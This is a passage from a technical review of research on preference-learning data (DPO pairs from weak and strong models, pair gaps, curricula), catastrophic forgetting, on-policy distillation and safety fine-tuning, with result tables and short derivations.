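Geng and colleagues tested general response quality by removing UltraFeedback responses from any model whose rating on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, was close to or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 57.8, averaged 54.0 after supervised fine-tuning and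 59.0 after DPO.

A weak model occasionally writes an excellent answer, so some chosen responses may have been better than the learner's own. The next experiment ruled this out. For 50,000 prompts, the learner, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, wrote the chosen response by always taking the most probable next token, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama wrote the rejected one. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on the learner's own responses lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, and the 1.1-point gap between training on the original pairs and on the reversed pairs is better evidence that the difference within pairs matters.

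### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training recipe. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, had collected responses from strong models to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used no judge. They took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

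| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs did as well as the original data. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of these pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9. The method also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the preference data its developers had used.

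Qwen 2.5 3B and Tülu had similar average scores, but on MATH Qwen scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test could be ordinary learning from a stronger model. The GSM8K result is harder to explain that way, because Tülu rose from 76.0 to 79.8 with chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored only 66.2 itself.

### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

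Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier that draws a flat boundary through the data and labels each point by the side it falls on. An arrow perpendicular to the boundary describes the classifier. If the data are spread evenly in all directions, accuracy depends only on the angle between this arrow and the correct classifier's arrow, and falls from 100% at 0 degrees to 50% at 90 degrees.

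Suppose a student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. On average, each step moves the student's arrow along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's. Each arrow consists of a part in the correct direction, whose length is the cosine α of its angle, and an error e at right angles to it. The better teacher has the larger α, so subtracting the worse teacher's arrow always leaves something in the correct direction, even if the student is better than both. The errors can still spoil this if they reinforce the student's own error. With c for the better teacher, r for the worse one and s for the student, a small step helps when

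$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_s^2) > \alpha_s \langle e_s,\, e_c - e_r \rangle.$$

In a space with many dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs help the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

The gain is small, though. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy in this example peaks at 80.2%. Moving about twice as far cancels the gain, and moving indefinitely far lowers accuracy to 57%, below both teachers. So the proof explains how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but not why the gains in language models are so large.

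### Why 81 headings is also a warning

The model's 81 headings score very well on the measure Geng and colleagues chose, but it had turned nearly every word into a heading. Its training pairs showed that more headings were better, but not when to stop adding them.

A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to explain this. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_c and π_r, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

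$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y|x)}{\pi_r(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the number of headings follows a normal distribution with the same spread in the chosen responses, the rejected responses and the reference policy. The formula then shifts the policy's average by the difference between the chosen and rejected averages, divided by β. If β is 0.1, a difference of one heading adds ten headings to the policy's average, whether the chosen responses average three or thirty. Reversing the pairs subtracts ten, and pairs with equal averages change nothing, which matches the pattern in the controls.

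Pairs that always favour more of a quality do little harm if more is always better, as with correctness. With length, caution and formatting, such pairs can push the model past the point where adding more makes responses worse.

### When the quality of the chosen response dominates

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT but, unlike delta learning, concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that of the rejected one much less. The researchers scored UltraFeedback responses with a reward model and built datasets that varied the chosen response's quality and the gap within pairs separately. The table is sorted by the average score of the chosen responses, and the last column shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7.

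| Chosen response's score | Pair gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate falls with each drop in the chosen response's score. A much wider gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 1.4 or 0.8 points when the chosen responses were identical, while better chosen responses added 8.7 or 7.1 points when the gap was nearly constant.

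The paper also argues from its formula that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the best policy is exactly the distribution of chosen responses. But the experiments used a β of 0.1, where the formula puts the best policy well beyond the chosen responses, so the measurements are stronger evidence for this limit than the formula is.

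A second argument in the paper is more convincing. Suppose the rejected responses are fresh samples from the current policy. Pushing down each sample changes the parameters, but the average push is zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y|x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

If β is small, the remaining objective is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. The experiments support this. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses had a win rate of 37.6, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the win rates were 19.0 and 18.7.

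By the same argument, delta learning from weak chosen responses should fail unless the rejected ones are weaker still. If the rejected responses come from the learner itself, only the chosen ones change it, and weak ones make it worse. Geng and colleagues' reversed control, which used the smaller Llama's responses as chosen and the learner's own as rejected, did lower the average score.

### Does a quality threshold reconcile the findings?

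Geng and colleagues suggest that the chosen response only needs to be about as good as the learner's own, and that beyond this level the gap within the pair matters more than further improvement in the chosen response. They trained Tülu on responses from all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always treating the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap in score up to about 0.55, then levelled off.

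They also compared the best dataset for each chosen model. Gains were smaller when the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than Tülu, and changed little once the chosen model was as strong as Tülu. Results levelled off even though larger chosen models could be paired with more rejected models, which gave them an advantage in this comparison.

The win rates in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* do not level off in this way. In another experiment, the researchers ranked five responses to each prompt and always rejected the worst. As the chosen response moved from fourth place to first, the win rate rose from 25.8 to 26.7, 30.9 and then 36.5, with the largest increase at the last step. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses raised the win rate to 35.8, so they were probably better than the learner's own. However, the paper does not report a score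 for the learner's own responses, so the lower-ranked chosen responses could lie on either side of the threshold.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Between the lowest and highest of these four ranks, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 10.7 points, but GSM8K accuracy rose by only 1.1 and instruction-following accuracy by 0.9. Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, only one of which is AlpacaEval 2. All the gaps in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may also have been wide enough to lie on the plateau, though the two papers use different scoring scales.

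A threshold therefore reconciles some of the results. The chosen response doesn't have to be better than the learner's own, but raising its quality well above the learner's level can still help, especially with open-ended requests. A direct test would score the learner's responses on the same scale as the pairs, then vary the chosen response's quality above and below that score while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected responses constant.

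Training can even do harm when both responses are high quality. Pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one left Tülu worse than before training. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, as in the earlier example where response B is rejected although it is better than the policy's usual output. That can't be the whole explanation, because preferring the 32-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter one did not make Tülu worse.

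### How bad the rejected response should be

When a model writes many responses to a prompt, developers usually pair the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that training on these pairs eventually gives worse results as the number of samples grows. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

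To find better pairs, they drew 200 samples per prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models, two Llamas and two Mistrals, on all 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. A partial repeat with 400 samples and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of 23.8 before training, gave similar results.

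| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two deviations above | 28.4 | |

The exact position of the rejected response matters less than avoiding the extremes. When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, moving the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean to the mean itself lowers results by only 0.9 points. Results fall sharply when the rejected response is almost as good as the chosen one or is the worst of 400. As in Geng and colleagues' experiments, the gap has to reach a certain size, after which widening it helps little.

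Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results from training with the lowest-scoring responses to overfitting. Pairing the best and worst responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. The worst of several hundred samples may also be unlikely, in which case squeezing could contribute, but they did not measure this.

Their practical recipe chooses the best of all the samples and rejects the worst of five random ones. They use that rejected response as a stand-in for one two standard deviations below the mean, although if scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 below. The recipe still works, as one would expect from the table. Results improved for all four models as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

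### Wanted and unwanted differences

A pair can have a wide gap in quality and still differ mostly in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tried to measure this with a ratio:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

The numerator grows with the difference between the two responses' rewards. In the denominator, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. A pair scores highly if a small change to the text makes a big difference to the reward. Long responses usually need more edits, so the ratio also tends to favour short ones.

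They used it to compare ways of building pairs from UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two of the three models they trained.

| Source of the pair | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Both from the model itself | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Both from Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
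| One from each, reward model picks the better | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| One from each, Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The last method had the lowest DCRM, and models trained with it did worse on most tests than before training. Yet it is almost the same as Geng and colleagues' method of always labeling the stronger model's response as preferred. The main difference is that Geng and colleagues used two models from one family, while Gemma and Mistral write in different styles. For example, Gemma used more emojis, and Huang and Goyal found such differences in the trained models' answers too. The labels were also less accurate, since the reward model scored Gemma's response higher only about 70% of the time. Pairing responses from a stronger and a weaker model is therefore useful only if the responses differ mainly in quality.

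Across a larger set of datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Selecting the pair with the highest DCRM from each model's existing samples raised LLaMA-3.2's win rate from 22.8 to 24.8 but left LLaMA-2's at 22.4.

Selecting LLaMA-2's pairs without the reward term, which left only similarity, lowered the win rate to 14.8. This fits the finding that similar pairs can cause likelihood displacement. Without the edit distance, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose to 24.0, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 16.1 to 14.6. So the reward difference is clearly needed, but the best way to measure unwanted differences is less certain.

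### Small gaps and easy-to-hard order

Around half of UltraFeedback's pairs have scores less than one point apart, so discarding pairs with small gaps removes much of the dataset. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, confirmed that such pairs are less useful for DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap ranges, and win rates fell as the gap narrowed.

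The MixDPO curriculum orders the pairs from widest to narrowest gap. For the 7,387 pairs with the narrowest gaps, it switches from DPO to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. If both responses are good, imitating one is safe, whereas DPO would also suppress the other.

On AlpacaEval 2, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 14.4 with MixDPO and 9.4 with DPO, though the DPO model came from an earlier project, so other details of training may have differed. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored lower than DPO, 16.6 against 20.4. Raising MixDPO's switching threshold from 0.5 points to 1 point lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 6.5, and raising it to 1.5 points lowered the win rate to 3.8, about where the model had started.

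In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training order with better controls. They sorted pairs by gap and by prompt complexity, which they estimated from how much perplexity varied across ten sampled responses. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs.

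| Order of training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.6 |
| Same stages, pairs assigned at random | 27.8 |
| Simple to complex prompts | 29.3 |
| Wide to narrow gaps | 32.1 |
| Both together | 35.1 |
| Both, with the model's progress setting the order | 35.6 |

The random-assignment control shows that training in stages does not help by itself. The standard deviations were between 0.6 and 0.9, so the advantage of ordering by gap is much larger than the noise. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern, scoring 40.1 with ordinary DPO, 42.5 with ordering by gap and 45.8 with both orderings. Human judges preferred the 8-billion-parameter model trained with both orderings in 58% of comparisons and the one trained with ordinary DPO in 27%.

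Li and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of gradient noise, arguing that narrow gaps make the weights in the DPO gradient vary widely between 0 and 1. This is doubtful, because when the policy barely separates the two responses, the weight is close to one half for every pair. They also did not try sorting from hard to easy, so their results show that sorting helps but not how much the direction matters.

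Larger models seem able to use a higher share of difficult pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) identifies difficult pairs by their high validation loss, which depends on the model in training as well as on the responses. Such pairs made training less effective overall, but among models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the larger ones benefited from a higher share of them.

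## Experiments on forgetting, generalization and safety

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained on chemistry questions may get worse at writing code. Most experiments on forgetting compare supervised fine-tuning, in which the responses usually come from another source, with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own. Few include preference pairs, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about preference learning.

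### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and for GRPO, which rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated tests of skills such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

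The amount of forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tests hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores substantially, most of all in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old tests.

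The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting policy and the trained one, KL(π₀‖π), measured on prompts from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without data from the old tasks. In the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small network that learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, it explained 96%, while measures of weight change explained at most 58%.

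### Separating distance from authorship

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the digit task to test whether forgetting depends on the source of the data or on how far the data move the policy. The network sorts an image of a 4 correctly if it answers with any even digit, so many different policies are perfectly accurate. They calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the starting policy in KL divergence and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised data therefore don't have to cause more forgetting, as long as they require only a small change to the policy.

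The four-response example shows what "closest" means. If a score of 6 counts as success, only B and D succeed, with starting probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01. The table compares three policies that always succeed. It uses KL(π‖π₀) instead of KL(π₀‖π) because the latter is infinite for a policy that rules out any response that π₀ can give.

| Policy | Probability of B | Probability of D | KL divergence from the start |
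|---|---|---|---|
| Successful responses in their original proportions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.56 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Always D | 0 | 1 | 4.61 |

For a policy that always gives the same response, this divergence equals the response's likelihood distance. Learning to always give D therefore moves the policy almost three times as far as learning to always give B. Sampling from the starting policy and discarding the failures gives the first policy in the table. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that no policy that always succeeds is closer to the starting policy. They also proved that, under idealized assumptions about which policies the model can represent, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the closest successful policy among them.

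Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways: it trains on the model's own answers, and it makes incorrect answers less likely. An experiment on the chemistry task compared four methods to find out which difference matters. Two used the model's own answers, one with and one without the push against incorrect ones. The other two used outside answers: supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on preference pairs without a reference policy. Both methods that used the model's own answers preserved old skills better, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

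*RL's Razor* uses preference pairs only in its SimPO runs, and both responses in those pairs came from outside the model being trained. Running SimPO on the model's own correct and incorrect answers would have tested on-policy pairs directly. DPO might also forget less than SimPO because its reference policy limits how far the model moves. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott saw no catastrophic forgetting after DPO on pairs from a weaker model.

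### How fresh the model's own responses must be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested how recent a model's own responses need to be. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), then measured the average drop on other tasks, including safety tests. The table shows gains and drops in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The supervised data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. REINFORCE is an older reinforcement-learning method that does not compare responses within a group.

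| Trained on | Gain: supervised | Gain: REINFORCE | Gain: GRPO | Drop elsewhere: supervised | Drop elsewhere: REINFORCE | Drop elsewhere: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 7.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot little, so GRPO's way of calculating advantages does not explain why GRPO preserved old skills. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

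The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The model still forgot a great deal when they sampled these answers only once, before training. When they sampled new answers at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Developers may therefore not need new samples at every step. However, DPO often uses pairs sampled once from the starting policy, which resembles the version that caused more forgetting.

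That failure is surprising given *RL's Razor*. Sampling from the starting policy and keeping the correct answers gives data from the successful policy closest to the starting one, so the model should have moved very little. Yet when the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on such answers to MMLU questions, its KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO, and its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points.

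A likely reason is that the model saw at most five answers per question, twice each, at a high learning rate, so it learned those particular answers rather than the distribution they came from. In the four-response example, this would be like moving from the first policy towards always giving B. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

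### Challenges to the KL explanation

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in other experiments. Across Chen and colleagues' runs with two small models, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. When a small Qwen model was trained on MMLU, its KL divergence was lower with its own fixed samples than with the larger Llama's answers (3.0 against 9.2), but it forgot slightly more (14.0 points against 11.9). In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlations were moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, but each came from only six runs.

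*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such exceptions. It proves that the loss on an old task is limited by how far the policy has moved on that task's own prompts. Movement on the new task's prompts is a good substitute only if the two sets of prompts are similar. For example, a policy could change its chemistry answers only slightly and still change its poems a lot.

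Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) present a more direct challenge in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students to match the token probabilities of 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, using text generated by either the student or the teacher and keeping other settings the same. Scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher rate. The source of the text made much less difference. In a sweep of learning rates on the arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less.

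*RL's Razor* compared the two methods across many settings, so learning rate alone can't explain its results. But some of the forgetting that other researchers attribute to off-policy data may come from training too aggressively. Piskorz and colleagues also used an unusually gentle form of off-policy training. Their teachers belonged to the same model family as the students, and each student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the token the teacher produced. Their result may not hold for training on single responses to which the student assigns a very low probability.

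### Letting a teacher grade the student's own responses

The choice between a weak model's own answers and a strong model's answers assumes that whoever writes a response also determines what the student learns from it. On-policy distillation separates the two. The student writes a response, and a stronger teacher calculates how probable it finds each token. For each token, the student receives a penalty of

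$$\log \pi(\text{token}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token}).$$

A token has a penalty of 2.3 if the student gives it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, and no penalty if the two probabilities are equal. The student therefore learns which parts of its own attempt went wrong. This training uses no preference pairs.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 examples. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines Lab estimated by extrapolation that supervised fine-tuning would need about 2 million examples to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much compute as on-policy distillation.

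The company also trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents, mixing in general chat responses to preserve its conversational skills. Responses from Qwen3-8B itself preserved these skills better than those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

A model can also act as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a copy of the student with an expert's answer in its prompt. The student answers without that help, then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% with the expert's answer in its prompt. The aided model was also closer to the unaided model than one fine-tuned on the expert answers was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

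When one model learned three tasks in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while supervised fine-tuning quickly eroded them. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The table shows its accuracy on direct questions and on questions that required using the new facts indirectly.

| Training | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
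|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

On the tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the student on responses written by the aided teacher. This worked better than fine-tuning on the expert's answers but worse than having the teacher grade the student's own responses. Since the teacher was the same in both cases, better supervision can't account for the whole improvement. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly found in its coding experiment that imitating the self-teacher's successful answers caused more forgetting than learning from the student's own attempts.

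Self-distillation depends on the model being able to use the expert's answer. On chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better with self-distillation, by 4 and 7 points. Self-distillation also had difficulty teaching a model to write out long chains of reasoning if it did not already do so. These results fit the theory of coverage.

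### Rejected responses and unfamiliar prompts

Training can also improve a model's answers to prompts unlike those it trained on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied how rejected responses contribute to this. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and recorded the final model's answers to new prompts. They then calculated, for earlier points in training, whether raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones each made those final answers more likely. To do this, they took the dot product of the gradient of each part of the DPO loss with the gradient of the loss on the final answers. A positive result means that the update moves the model towards those answers.

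On prompts similar to the training data, raising the probability of the chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers. On prompts from a different dataset, this was true only early in training. Later, lowering the probability of the rejected responses moved the model towards its final answers, while raising that of the chosen ones moved it away. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch. The choice of rejected responses may therefore matter most for prompts that the developer did not include in the training data.

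A model can move towards its final answers without improving, so Wang and colleagues also removed each part of the loss at the stage when it worked against those answers. Win rates fell in both cases, which suggests that each part usefully limits the other's effect. Squeezing could contribute to the late effect, because the final answers consist of the model's most probable tokens, but it would not explain why the effect appeared only on unfamiliar prompts.

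In *Metis-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, using a vision-language model. Supervised fine-tuning learned the required answer format faster, but DPO did better when the test required a different format. Adding a supervised term to DPO worked best overall.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions had more influence than other wrong answers. Training on correct answers alone did little to make the plausible wrong ones less likely. A model's own mistakes are often plausible, which is an argument for on-policy rejected responses.

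Unlike these studies, Yan and colleagues compared on-policy with off-policy pairs. Their 33-billion-parameter model scored the same with both on mathematics problems from an unfamiliar test. Outside preference learning, Piskorz and colleagues found that students trained on their own text did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage did not reliably persist through later reinforcement learning.

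### Safety training with responses from several models

In safety training, the source of the pairs can make a large difference. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of general and safety data. They then trained each with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only how they built the pairs. They gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that received the most harmful rating.

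| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average of six models | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response in the dataset | Model's own | 56.5 | 64 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8 | 56 | 66 |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 54.8 | 50 | 68 |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28.3 | 26 | 40 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22.2 | 30 | 39 |
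| Original pair, labelled by people | Original pair, labelled by people | 25.7 | 27 | 41 |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14.3 | 16 | 29 |

Pairs of each model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. In a separate experiment with general prompts, average scores on five general tests differed by at most two points between methods, so a developer who checked only those averages could have missed how much the data source matters for safety.

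Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results in the first three rows to how easily a model can distinguish the two sources of responses. If every chosen response comes from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the model, the model can satisfy the DPO loss by learning GPT-4o's style. The training loss for these pairs fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier separated the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly. The model's own best and worst responses were harder to separate. Moderately separable pairs gave the lowest rates, probably because pairs that are too similar contain little information about safety.

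The researchers could not identify the features the models had learned. For one model, matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses lowered the rate of harmful responses only from 51% to 49%. The rate was 60% after removing formatting differences and 53% after matching the responses for relevance.

Labelling probably also contributed. In the first three rows, the source alone determined which response was chosen, and nobody checked which was safer. If the model refused a harmful request and GPT-4o answered it, DPO would make the refusal less likely. In a fairer comparison, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from either the model's own samples or the pool of 11 models. The averages were 14.3% with the model's own samples and 22.2% with the pool. The model's own samples did better in all six cases, but in three of them by only two or three points, which could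 be chance with 100 requests.

The result also depends on the measure. On a cruder test that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, the harmful-response rate averaged 36% with the 11-model pool and 54% with the models' own responses. The evidence that a model's own responses are safer than a well-labelled mixture is therefore weaker than the evidence against labelling pairs by their source, which is strong. A model's own responses can also make it less safe, as when near-identical refusals caused likelihood displacement and made Llama refuse less.

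### Narrowing and repeated errors

Training a model repeatedly on its own output can make its responses less varied. Suppose a developer draws 20 successful responses from the four-response policy, and the trained model reproduces exactly those 20. D makes up about 5% of successes, so there is a 38% chance that none of the 20 is D. If so, D, the highest-scoring response, disappears and no later round can sample it.

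Variety also shrinks on average. Let H be the chance that two responses drawn from the policy differ. After one round with n samples, two draws from the new policy come from the same stored sample with probability 1/n, so the expected value of H becomes

$$H_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) H.$$

With 20 samples per round, about half the variety is left after 14 rounds. Real models lose it more slowly if they generalize from their samples instead of copying them. Rewards that favour a few responses can speed up the loss.

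A common test for narrowing is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model becomes more reliable at one solution but loses the others, pass@1 can rise while pass@128 falls. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), replaying the model's past successes during GRPO training preserved pass@k at high k better than standard GRPO. The replayed responses came from older versions of the policy, so slightly off-policy data helped keep solutions that the current policy was losing.

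A model can train on its own responses without narrowing. Self-distillation achieved higher pass@k than both the original model and supervised fine-tuning for every k up to 128. Piskorz and colleagues found that pass@k rose more with a loss that penalized students for missing tokens the teacher considered likely than with one that penalized them for writing tokens the teacher considered unlikely.

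Repeated sampling can also reinforce a labeller's mistakes, as in the earlier experiment where iterative DPO with 45% of its labels flipped got worse with every round. Even a good teacher can pass on unwanted habits. In self-distillation, the teacher was given an expert's answer and sometimes began its own with phrases such as "Based on the text", which the student copied although it had no such text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each response during training largely removed these phrases without lowering accuracy.

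## Experiments on problem difficulty and fading hints in reinforcement learning

In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is right, so training needs no judge. A policy's success rate on a problem directly measures how far the problem is from what the policy can do. Researchers can vary this distance by choosing easier or harder problems, or by giving the policy part of a solution and then less of it as the policy improves. They have tested both approaches mostly in reinforcement learning.

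Most of these experiments use GRPO or a close variant, which compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. The policy therefore learns nothing when every attempt in the group is right or every one is wrong. This happens often. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts at more than half of the problems in a public training set.

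### Keeping problems of intermediate difficulty

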